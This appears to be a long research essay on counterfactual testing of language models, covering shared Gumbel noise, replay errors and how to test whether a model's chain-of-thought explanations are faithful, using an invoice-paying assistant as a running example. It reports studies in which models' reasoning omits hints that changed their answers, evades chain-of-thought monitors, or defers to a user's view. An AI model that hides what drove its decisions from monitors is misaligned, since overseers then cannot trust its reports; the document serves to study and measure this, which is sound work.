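Blocking can force the model to write something unusual. If the model would mention the matching amount at some point 99% of the time, the replacement has to come from the remaining 1%, which might include "The amount does not match". The tester should read a sample of the replacements, and should also block some unrelated content that returns about as often, to see whether repeated interference alone changes the payment rate. Even successful blocking affects only the model's own text. The purchase order is still in the prompt, so the assistant can compare the amounts when it decides without writing about them.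 To block this route as well, the tester would have to alter the purchase order.

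## Whether the random draws should also stay fixed

A coin is in the air, and you decline to bet on heads. It lands heads. Most people would agree that if you had bet, you would have won. The philosopher Michael Slote published this example in 1978 and credited it to Sidney Morgenbesser. The example is a puzzle only if the coin is truly random, meaning that nothing before the landing determined the result.

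Regenerating a transcript raises the same question. The assistant answered "yes" and paid partly because of how its random draws came out. If a tester changes the answer to "no" and lets the model continue, it makes new draws, which is like tossing the coin again after you have placed the bet.

### Would it still have landed heads?

The case for keeping the heads is that your bet couldn't have affected the coin. In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein knows of only one explicit argument for keeping them, by Arif Ahmed. Ahmed argues that declining the bet was causally irrelevant to the toss, so it made no difference to it. If something made no difference to an event, the event would still have happened without it. So the coin would still have landed heads if you had bet.

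We often reason this way. *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell, 2021) gives several cases in the style of the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. In one, a goalkeeper has to dive before she knows where the ball will go, and happens to dive the right way. The striker thinks she would have scored by aiming at the other side, which assumes that the goalkeeper would still have dived the same way. In another, your rival wins a lottery at odds of a million to one. If any change in the past meant a new draw, you could regret not scratching your nose a moment earlier, because your rival would then almost certainly have lost.

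*Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity* (Schaffer, 2004) builds this idea into Lewis's similarity criteria by counting only facts that are causally independent of the supposition. The coin's landing heads is therefore held fixed when you suppose that you had bet, but not when you suppose that you had swatted the coin in mid-air, since that interferes with the toss. Schaffer notes that this matches our intuitions. Most of us would also hesitate to say that the coin would have landed heads if somebody else had tossed it.

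Loewenstein thinks this last case is a problem for the rule. Suppose a machine tosses the coin at random when someone presses a button, with a one-half chance of heads whoever presses it. Neither your bet nor a different person pressing the button changes that chance, so why should the actual result count in one case and not in the other?

Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, argues that the intuition about the coin comes from a habit of deterministic thinking. He describes a poker player, Doyle, who folds a three and a five of clubs and then sees the dealer turn over the ace, two and four. If the cards came from a shuffled deck, Doyle is right to think that he would have won, because the order of the deck was already settled. But if a truly random device generates the cards after the betting, nothing settles beforehand which cards will appear. Keeping all the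 causes the same would then keep only the probabilities the same, so different cards might have appeared if he had bet.

Goodsell also gives up the intuition, but for a logical reason. Imagine infinitely many isolated coins that all land heads by coincidence, and pick one of them. If the other coins had been mixed, with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, your coin would apparently still have landed heads. But one coin can't affect whether an infinite collection is mixed, so the others are mixed exactly when the whole collection is. Assuming that equivalent suppositions have the same consequences, your coin would also have landed heads if the whole collection had been mixed. The same argument applies to every coin, but the coins can't all land heads in a mixed collection.

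The argument depends on the principle about equivalent suppositions. Stalnaker and Lewis both accept it, but Schaffer acknowledges that his amendment puts it in doubt, because it makes similarity depend on how we state the supposition. The paradox also needs a supposition about an overall pattern that doesn't specify which coins change. A tester who writes "no" at a particular place in a transcript makes a much more specific supposition.

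### The computer as a shuffled deck

A language model usually gets its random draws from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows entirely from its starting state. This program is more like the shuffled deck than like Phillips's card generator. If its numbers don't depend on what the assistant answers, even Phillips could accept that they would have been the same had the assistant answered differently.

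The choice between paying and holding the invoice causally depends on the answer, however, because a "no" changes the probability of payment. Only the random number behind the choice is causally independent of the answer. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes an account of counterfactuals that treats the coin like this random number. The post writes the result of the bet as W = B × H, where B is 1 if you bet on heads, H is 1 if the coin lands heads, and W is 1 if you win. We keep H at its actual value of 1, change B from 0 to 1, and get W = 1.

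For the assistant, the equation would be

decision = f(text so far, random number)

To find out what the model would have done, we keep the random number, change the text and compute the decision again. This is Pearl's method with the random number as the background factor. But the answer depends on *f*, the rule that turns a random number into a token, and rules that produce exactly the same probabilities can give different answers.

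### Adding noise to the scores

The rule that researchers have used most for this is the Gumbel-max method, which works as follows.

1. Take the logarithm of each token's probability. (The model's raw scores work equally well, because they differ from these logarithms only by a constant.)
2. Draw a separate random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution. To do this, draw *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute −ln(−ln *u*).
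3. Add each random number to its token's logarithm, and choose the token with the highest total.

Choosing the token with the highest total picks each token with exactly its original probability. If a token has probability *p* and noise *g*, its total is ln *p* + *g*, which we can convert into the waiting time exp(−(ln *p* + *g*)). Gumbel noise makes this an exponential waiting time with rate *p*, like the wait for a bus that arrives on average *p* times an hour. The token with the highest total has the shortest wait. A token's chance of having the shortest wait is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Since the rates here sum to 1, that chance is *p*.

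To see how a run would have gone after an alteration, the tester needs the noise from the original run. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each token so they can reproduce the noise later. This takes little memory, but the operator has to set it up before the run.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to work backwards from text to noise that could have produced it when nobody recorded the original noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the algorithm draws one of them at random. At each position, it draws the highest total and assigns it to the token that actually appeared. It then draws a total for every other token, on the condition that it is lower. Subtracting the scores from these totals leaves a set of noise that reproduces the original text exactly. The tester adds this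 noise to the new scores after the alteration, and repeats the whole procedure to see how much the result varies.

Reconstructing the noise requires access to the model's scores and assumes that the software used Gumbel noise to choose its tokens. If it chose them another way, the algorithm reconstructs noise that the software never used.

### A single payment decision

Suppose for simplicity that the assistant decides with a single token immediately after its answer. It pays the invoice with probability 0.80 after "yes" and 0.28 after "no", and otherwise holds it. In the run under test, it said "yes" and paid.

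With Gumbel noise, it pays if

ln P(pay) + noise for "pay" > ln P(hold) + noise for "hold"

So only the difference between the two noise values matters. After "yes", the assistant pays if the difference is above ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.386. After "no", the difference has to be above ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.944.

| Noise for "pay" minus noise for "hold" | Share of runs | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
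| Above 0.944 | 28% | pays | pays |
| Between −1.386 and 0.944 | 52% | pays | holds |
| Below −1.386 | 20% | holds | holds |

The assistant paid after "yes", which rules out the bottom row and leaves 80% of runs. Runs in which it would have paid after either answer make up 28% of all runs, so with the draws fixed, the probability that it would have paid after "no" is 0.28/0.80 = 0.35. With fresh draws the probability is 0.28, because the new draw is independent of the old one.

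Other rules for choosing tokens could give other answers. Statisticians call any way of linking the two decisions a coupling if each decision keeps its own probability. The assistant can't pay in both versions more often than it pays after "no", so the share of runs with two payments is at most 0.28. That share is at least 0.80 + 0.28 − 1 = 0.08, because the share of runs with at least one payment can't exceed 1. Dividing both limits by 0.80 shows that, among runs where the assistant pays in the other version, the share where it also pays after "no" is between 0.10 and 0.35.

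Shared Gumbel noise therefore gives the top of the range. Reaching the bottom would require an odd rule, such as paying after "yes" when a uniform random number is below 0.80, and after "no" when it is above 0.72. No one would build this, but ordinary testing could not rule it out, because it produces the same payment rates, 0.80 and 0.28.

All these couplings give the same total effect, and the choice among them matters only when we ask about a run whose outcome we already know. With shared Gumbel noise, an assistant that held the invoice after "yes" would certainly have held it after "no" too. Averaged over all runs, the payment rate after "no" is 0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.28.

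In the full example, the assistant writes reasoning before it decides, and in the run under test that reasoning was favourable. If we treat the kind of reasoning as a single draw and share its noise too, it would still have been favourable after "no" with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The probability of payment is then 0.375 × (0.7/0.9) + 0.625 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.36. Real reasoning involves hundreds of draws, and each draw's noise is tied to a position in the text. If the new version uses one more token to say the same thing, every later word is sampled with noise drawn for a different place, and sharing the noise no longer helps the text return to the original.

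### Counterfactual stability

Gumbel noise gives 0.35 because it favours keeping what actually happened. Michael Oberst and David Sontag introduced the underlying property, counterfactual stability, in a 2019 paper on evaluating sequences of decisions. Suppose the original run produced token *t*, and let *p* and *p′* be the probabilities before and after the alteration. Then a different token *s* can replace *t* only if

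p′(s) / p(s) > p′(t) / p(t)

The alteration must have multiplied the probability of *s* by a larger factor than the probability of *t*. Changing "yes" to "no" multiplies the probability of holding by 3.6 and the probability of payment by 0.35, so a payment can become a hold but not the reverse.

Chatzi and colleagues tested the effect on longer texts. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island but loses her crew and family and ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With fresh random draws, the story diverged after a few words. With the original draws, it stayed identical for another sentence or so, but then the captain wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words.

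They also compared the two methods on 2,000 questions that users had asked chatbots. They changed one token in the first half of each reply and, separately, one in the second half. For both models they tried, the text after the change was closer to the original with shared noise than with fresh draws. The difference was smaller, but still there, with a standard sampler that isn't guaranteed to be stable.

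In another experiment, the researchers had models invent people for a census, with sex listed before occupation and income. Changing a man to a woman in Llama 3's records usually left his income the same or lowered it, and changing a woman to a man usually left hers the same or raised it. Comparing medians would have missed this bias, because the men and women in the original records had the same median income. Fresh draws would have shown the same average effect, but they would also have changed many people's incomes by chance. Sharing the noise lets the researchers say that a particular person's income would have stayed the same.

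Ravfogel and colleagues altered the model instead of the text. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. In another, they replaced Llama 3 with the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. They gave the original models the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, inferred the noise behind the continuations, and reused it with the altered models. The edit to GPT2-XL changed about 10–15% of the text, even though most of the sentences had nothing to do with museums. The other alterations changed more. In one case, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player.

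Fresh draws would be nearly useless for this purpose, because they would change most of the text even if the model were unaltered. With shared noise, an unaltered model reproduces every word, so any difference comes from the alteration. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because one changed word can lead to an entirely different sentence. A very small change in the probabilities may therefore cause a large change in the text.

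### Beckers's objection

Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that none of this is necessary to say what a model would have written. To find out, we can simply run it on the altered prompt. In symbols, if the model wrote *y* in response to *x*, the probability that it would have written *y\** in response to *x\** is

P\*(y\* | x, y, x\*) = P(y\* | x\*)

The original output *y* does not appear on the right, so it has no bearing on the answer. For the invoice, that means 0.28.

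Beckers proves this from a general account of causal models that contain real chance. On this account, we learn from an actual outcome only what happened given its actual causes, so the outcome stays the same in the imagined situation if all those causes do. If any of them changes, we go back to the ordinary probabilities. In a language model, every later token depends directly on all the text before it, including the altered word. No later token therefore has the same causes as before, and we use the ordinary probabilities for all of them. The theorem concerns altered prompts, but an altered answer works the same way if we treat everything up to the answer as the prompt.

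On this account, Morgenbesser's coin would still have landed heads if you had bet differently, because your bet is not among the causes of the toss. Beckers disagrees with Chatzi and colleagues about whether a language model contains anything like that coin. They divide each choice of token into probabilities, which depend on the text, and noise, which doesn't, while Beckers treats the choice as a single chance event.

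Beckers leaves out the noise because it belongs to the implementation. If the random number generator takes its starting state from the clock, a counterfactual that includes this detail could have an answer that depends on whether the assistant ran on Tuesday or Wednesday, which is clearly not what we want to know about a model. The Gumbel method doesn't describe the actual machine either, since Chatzi and colleagues replace the original sampler with one they chose.

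Beckers also objects that shared noise makes outcomes close to the original more likely. This hinders the search for a counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the input that leads to a very different output. For example, a tester who wants to know what would have made the assistant refuse to pay will find fewer refusals if the method tends to preserve the payment.

The Gumbel method also shifts probabilities in a way that stability does not require. In an example that Beckers takes from Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the middle one occurs. An alteration then changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0 and 0.6, which makes the middle outcome impossible. Gumbel noise gives the other two outcomes counterfactual probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, although stability allows either outcome and there seems to be no reason to depart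 from 0.4 and 0.6. This happens because both outcomes lost to the middle one, which makes it less likely that either had very high noise, and the less probable outcome needs higher noise to win.

Beckers gets stability without noise by discarding the outcomes that stability forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the invoice example, this gives a payment probability of 0.28 if the assistant originally paid and 0 if it originally held. The average over many runs is then 0.80 × 0.28 = 0.224, which is too low, because the assistant actually pays 28% of the time after "no". Shared Gumbel noise and fresh draws both give the correct rate.

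### When shared noise is worth having

Beckers doesn't see the two approaches as rivals, and accepts that stability is useful for some purposes. One such purpose is answering a question about a particular run. A manager who asks whether *this* payment would have gone through after a "no" already knows that it went through after a "yes", and may want the answer to take that into account.

If the operator recorded the random numbers and knows how the software turned them into tokens, replaying them shows what would have happened on that machine without the "yes". Otherwise, the probability that the payment would still have been made could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.35, and I would report that range. The probability that the payment depended on the "yes" is therefore at least 0.65, whatever the coupling. Shared Gumbel noise gives exactly 0.65, and for any decision between two options it gives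 the lowest value possible.

Fixing the draws also lets a tester compare two versions with fewer runs, which doesn't require any view about what would really have happened. Beckers cites follow-up work by Nina Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) that uses shared noise to compare the quality of different language models. The reduction in runs can be large when the two versions behave almost identically. For example, the control edit that replaced "yes" with "correct" lowered the payment rate from 0.80 to 0.76. With fresh draws, the variance of the difference between one run of each version is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.342. With shared noise, the decisions differ in only 4% of pairs, and the variance is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.038. The tester needs about 370 pairs for an interval of ± 0.02, compared with 3,300 runs of each version with fresh draws.

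For "yes" and "no", the variance falls only from 0.362 to 0.250, which saves about a third of the runs. These figures are for a single-token decision, where a tester who can see the probabilities doesn't need to sample. If the model reasons at length before deciding, the saving will shrink as the two texts diverge.

### Errors from re-entering saved text

Replaying a run requires the same probabilities as well as the same noise. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. A tester who returns to the middle of a saved transcript usually enters the text again, and the model recomputes those results in larger blocks. This changes the rounding slightly, as does a change in the server's batch size.

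*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how much this matters. Models with up to about 7 billion parameters worked through school mathematics problems, and Matteson looked at tokens where the model's top two choices had been close. At each one, the model continued several times from the token it had written and several times from the runner-up. The difference in the share of correct answers estimates how much the token mattered.

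Matteson made every estimate three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored results and then once after clearing them and entering the text again. The percentages below show how often an estimate's sign (positive, zero or negative) differed from the first pass. They leave out tokens where all three estimates were zero.

| Model | Continuations of each token | Stored results used again | Text entered again |
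|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, batch-invariant arithmetic | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Batch-invariant arithmetic adds numbers in an order that doesn't depend on how the server groups its work. It removed all the differences, which is good evidence that rounding caused them, although Matteson tried it on only ten problems.

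The other rows look worse than they are because, with four continuations, a single changed answer moves the estimate by 0.25, and most changes were between zero and some other value. In the first row, estimates changed sign only 3.9% of the time when Matteson re-entered the text, compared with 1.1% with the stored results. The errors also seemed to cancel out, with a mean shift of −0.011 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.006). A payment rate averaged over many continuations should therefore be safe.

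Picking out individual tokens is much less reliable. Matteson selected the tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction, as some methods for finding critical tokens do. For Qwen2.5-7B with four continuations, the tokens selected in both the first pass and the re-entered pass made up 68% of those selected in either. This overlap was only 84% even for the two passes from stored results.

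Matteson did not compare re-entered passes with each other, so his experiment doesn't show how much such passes vary. The results also cover only close choices, on one kind of problem and one type of hardware. Matteson develops a tool for saving a model's stored results, so he has an interest in the finding, but his first recommendation is batch-invariant arithmetic, which others developed.

Reusing the original noise can fail if rounding changes even a single token. Before altering anything, the tester should replay the original transcript with the same noise and check that the text matches word for word. If the unaltered "yes" run doesn't end in the same payment for the same reasons, the tester can't attribute a different result after "no" to the changed answer.

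## Testing whether a model's stated reasons explain its decision

Suppose the assistant writes that it is paying the invoice because the supplier is verified and has worked with the company since 2019. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it gives the reasons that led to the decision. To test this, we can alter each stated reason in turn, regenerate the rest, and see whether the assistant still pays. We can also alter things the reasoning doesn't mention.

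### Four possible results

Suppose the payment rate is 0.80 before any alteration, and four separate alterations give these results.

| Alteration | Payment rate afterwards | Does the reasoning give this as a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the verification answer to "no" | 0.28 | Yes |
| Delete "Please pay today" from the invoice | 0.55 | No |
| Change "since 2019" to "since last month" | 0.79 | Yes |
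| Change a digit in the reference number | 0.80 | No |

The verification result is consistent with the stated reason but doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. The assistant may write "the supplier is verified" in every approval as a set phrase, while basing its decision only on the bare "yes".

The deleted line is the clearest sign of an unfaithful explanation, because it raised the payment rate by 25 points and the assistant didn't mention it in its reasoning. Im and colleagues found that models similarly left out a user's suggestion that had affected their moral verdicts. But the assistant still pays 55% of the time without the line, so the line may not have affected many of its payments.

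The third result suggests that the long relationship made no difference, although the assistant cited it. It could still be a back-up reason that matters only when the supplier is unverified. The tester can check this by making the same change after a "no". If the payment rate then falls from 0.28 to 0.10, the relationship does matter.

The reference number probably had no influence on the decision, but an unchanged payment rate can't rule out an influence. Changing the number can make the assistant pay in some runs where it would have refused, and refuse in equally many where it would have paid, which leaves the rate unchanged.

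A model can also mention something without giving it as a reason. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that models often restate every fact about a patient before they start reasoning, then use only some of them. Their automated judge therefore had three labels: not mentioned, mentioned, and used in the reasoning. Only the last counted as acknowledging an influence.

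All four results depend on many runs, because sampling noise in a single rerun could make the reference number look like a hidden influence or the verification answer look irrelevant.

### Hints that models don't mention

Turpin and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models worked examples before each question. In one version, they reordered the options so that the correct answer to every example was A. This pattern influenced the models' answers to new questions, but the models' reasoning didn't mention it.

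In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints included a user's opinion, a visual pattern and an answer hidden in metadata. Depending on the model, 39.7% to 89.9% of the hints that changed an answer were acknowledged. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, had the highest rate, so the low figures from 2025 don't hold for all reasoning models.

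These percentages depend on how the text is classified. Young cites earlier work in which three automated methods classified the same 10,276 cases and gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and leave out most of it anyway.

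Some of the changed answers may also be due to chance. Young's total of 41,832 runs equals one run of each model on each question without a hint, plus one with each of the six hints. The temperature was zero, but this doesn't remove all variation. If a quarter of the changes were accidental, a model that acknowledged every real influence and claimed no others would score only 75%.

Hints are becoming less useful for testing the strongest models because those models are less likely to follow them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. If a model ignores every hint, the tester has no cases to score, but the model's explanations of other decisions could still be unfaithful.

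### Comparing rates

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) avoids judging influence from single changed answers. It concerns monitors, usually other language models, that read a model's reasoning to predict some property of its behaviour. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, describe its three types of test:

- **Intervention:** can the monitor tell that a change to the input or environment influenced the behaviour?
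- **Process:** when the model answers correctly, can the monitor identify a valid route to the answer?
- **Outcome:** can the monitor detect a property of the output, such as cheating on a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly?

The intervention test is the one that uses altered inputs. Let p₁ be the rate of the decision with the feature present and p₀ the rate without it. Then

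R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of those decisions that could have depended on the feature. If *m* is the share in which the monitor finds the feature's influence in the reasoning, the score is

min(1, m / R)

For the assistant's "yes", R is (0.80 − 0.28)/0.80 = 0.65, the same minimum we found when comparing ways of fixing the random draws. If the assistant's reasoning cites verification in 70% of paid runs, it gets a perfect score, because 0.70 is more than 0.65.

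That score can be too generous. Out of 100 paid runs, at least 65 depended on the "yes" and 70 cite it, but they may not be the same runs. If exactly 65 depended on it, up to 35 of the citations could come from the other 35 runs, leaving only 35 citations for the 65 that matter. Fu and colleagues prove that the monitor's true detection rate, among decisions that wouldn't have occurred without the feature, lies between

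max(0, (m + R − 1) / R) and min(1, m / R)

For the assistant, this is between 54% and 100%. The two limits can move in opposite directions. After Fu and colleagues trained a small model to explain itself better, a score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points on one task, while the same score based on the lower limit fell by 6.22 points.

A low score is more informative, because it means that some influence goes unacknowledged even when citations are matched to decisions as generously as possible. Bürger and colleagues found low scores when the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid disease. They deleted one fact about the patient at a time and sampled at least 1,000 chains of reasoning for each version of the cases they scored. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the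 reasoning almost never gave either as a reason.

Bürger and colleagues used only cases where the model, forced to answer without reasoning, gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1%, so it can't simply have been justifying an answer it already had. They also restored the missing fact only at the point where the model had settled on an answer, keeping the earlier reasoning fixed. This produced about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of each fact's influence therefore seems to pass through the reasoning without the fact being stated there as a reason, much like the gradual effect of hints that Macar and colleagues describe.

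When a model can fall back on other evidence, R can greatly underestimate how often it relies on a feature. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that always relies on one laboratory value and always gets the diagnosis right. Without that value, it would still get the diagnosis right half the time from other evidence. R is then 0.5, even though the model used the value every time.

### Predicting other decisions from an explanation

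A good explanation should also let us predict what the model would do in similar cases. If the assistant says it paid an invoice because the supplier is verified, we expect it to hold the same invoice from an unverified supplier. Counterfactual simulatability is how well a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to altered inputs.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether a reader could use a model's free-text explanation to predict its answers to altered questions. They defined precision as the share of predictions that matched the model's answers, counting only questions for which the explanation implied an answer. In one example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same of pork belly, but it answered that pork belly was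 not hard to find.

Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Explanations that people found more convincing were no better for predicting the model's answers, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its explanations more faithful.

A precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the reader may have been able to guess from the original answer alone. Mayne and colleagues therefore had five language models predict each answer with and without the explanation. They then calculated

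gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 83%, the gain is 0.08/0.25 = 32%, meaning that the explanation removed about a third of the errors. (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after design with people as well as models.)

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on short descriptions such as a patient's symptoms. The altered inputs were real cases from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%. But about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 said that a car should stay on course and hit four men, rather than swerve and hit four women, because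 it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

An explanation can help readers predict a model's decisions even when it is written without knowledge of what caused them. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain in readers' predictions fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The models' own explanations were consistently better, but other models' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

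### Training for explanations that predict

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use simulatability as a training signal. Their method works as follows.

1. Make a pair of inputs, for example a question with a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the same question without it.
2. Run the model on both inputs.
3. Give another model the first input with its reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the second.
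4. If the prediction is wrong, have the trained model rewrite its reasoning until the prediction is right, for up to ten attempts.
5. Train the model towards reasoning that allows correct predictions and away from reasoning that doesn't.

The main result was a 35-point gain in monitor accuracy on questions with cues. Monitor accuracy here means √(recall × specificity), where recall is how often the monitor detects a cue that changed the answer, and specificity is how often it correctly finds no influence. Plain accuracy would be misleading because most cues don't change the answer, so a monitor that never reported influence would usually be right. On one set of logic questions, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

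For more general changes, such as asking about a different substance, training raised prediction accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict even without its reasoning. Training also helped little with cues that argued *against* an option, raising the score from 53% to 57%.

One published example concerns a woman who ate her husband's doughnut. The user suggests that she did nothing wrong, which changes the model's answer. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its reasoning but justified its answer by calling the act minor. Hase and Potts say this reasoning does not mention the opinion, which shows how easily mentioning an opinion is confused with giving it as a reason. After training, the model argued that she was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

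The new reasoning allows a correct prediction, but in it the model argues for the opposite conclusion before deferring to the user, so it isn't simply a more honest report of the old reasoning. Training may have changed how the model reaches its answer as well as what it discloses.

### Finding causes nobody planted

Researchers use hints and cues to test influences they already have in mind. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected causes of a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model picks out odd behaviour and suggests causes. The investigator then edits the prompt 5 to 15 times and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A separate model reviews the evidence.

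In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names apparently caused the mistake, because the function doesn't use "max" as a maximum.

Karvonen and colleagues score predictions using only the measured results and keep the investigator's explanation separate. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out everything in between. With 30 responses per version, a measured change of 50 points is very unlikely to occur by chance. The "false" label is less certain, since a real change from 65%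 to 35% would be measured as 15 points or less about one time in nine.

They also ran the system on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. When asked to pick two television programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and wrote that it was a big hit. When the programme moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, about as often as random picking would. The reasoning didn't mention that position mattered, but popularity may also have affected the choice. A tester could check this by putting an obscure programme at the top and seeing whether the model picks it as reliably.

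Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, the transcript and a proposed edit, and had it predict these effects. Its predictions didn't improve with any of three tools that translate the tested model's activations into words or labelled features. Training a model on the results of past edits did help it predict its own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same data predicted it equally well. These results show no sign of the small advantage from self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues found, though the two studies used very different tasks.

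### When other runs are a fair test of one explanation

All these methods test an explanation against decisions from other runs. The assistant explains why it paid in this run, and the tester observes what it does when it starts again from an altered input, where its reasoning may be quite different.

Suppose another assistant always pays after "yes". It pays because the supplier is verified in half of those runs and because of the long relationship in the other half, and it always gives the true reason. After a "no", it pays in half of its runs. A reader who sees "I paid because the supplier is verified" predicts that it would refuse after a "no", while a reader who sees the other reason predicts that it would still pay. Each prediction is right half the time, so the readers do no better than chance even though every explanation is true.

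For this assistant, R is 0.5 and half the explanations cite verification, so Guan's score is 1, which is correct. But an assistant that always gave the wrong one of the two reasons would have the same rates and therefore the same score. The lower limit from Fu and colleagues is 0 for both assistants, as it should be, because both have the same rates.

Bürger and colleagues conclude that such experiments can't label individual explanations as faithful or unfaithful. They point out that fixing the random draws doesn't solve this, because two runs with different draws may contain identical reasoning, yet only one may change its answer after the alteration. The tester would then have to call the same text faithful in one run and unfaithful in the other. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also warns against treating a single run's output as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

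Other runs are a fair test in three situations:

- **The explanation makes a general claim.** "I don't pay unverified suppliers" is about other cases, so a payment to an unverified supplier counts against it whatever the reasoning in that run.
- **The reasons are stable.** If the assistant gives the same reason in nearly every run on the unaltered invoice, the explanation being tested is at least typical.
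- **The alteration nearly eliminates the decision.** If the assistant never pays after a "no", every payment after a "yes" depended on it, and the two limits on the detection rate meet.

Mayne and colleagues estimated how much random variation lowers a score by running two models repeatedly and calculating the gain for an ideal predictor that always chose the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal gain was 77.8% and the measured gain was 35.6%, so variation accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%, so variation accounts for about a seventh.

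To test the explanation of one particular run, I would keep that run's reasoning, add a message just before the decision saying that the supplier's verification has been withdrawn, and sample the decision many times. I would do this for runs that cited the verification and for runs that cited the long relationship instead. If the assistant refuses far more often in the runs that cited verification, its stated reasons reflect what each decision depended on at that point. However, the assistant may be responding to the reason because it has just read it, so this doesn't show that the reason was important when the assistant first wrote it.

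### What a report should state

Readers need the following information to judge a test of this kind:

- the exact alteration, and the results of control edits such as a paraphrase
- the model version and settings, which text the tester kept, and which text the model wrote again
- the number of runs of each version, and both decision rates with their intervals
- the rule for deciding that a feature had an influence, and how many cases that rule left out
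- whether the same runs served both to select the cases and to score them, which Bürger and colleagues show biases the result
- whether the judge read the full reasoning, a summary or only the final answer
- what counted as giving a reason, and how often the judge agreed with a person
- how often the reasoning cited features that made no measurable difference
- for simulatability, how well the reader predicted without the explanation
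- whether the conclusion is about one run, one invoice or the assistant in general.

For the invoice, the report might state that the assistant paid in 80 of 100 new runs after "yes" and 28 of 100 after "no", a difference of 0.52 with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.64. It paid in 76 of 100 runs after "correct". In 56 of the 80 paid runs, its full reasoning included verification as a reason, and the judge agreed with a human reader on 47 of 50 paragraphs. Of the payments that depended on the "yes", the estimated share in which the reasoning acknowledged it is therefore between 54% and 100%, before allowing for sampling error. The assistant also cited the long relationship in 60 of the 80 paid runs, although changing the relationship's start date lowered the payment rate by only one percentage point.
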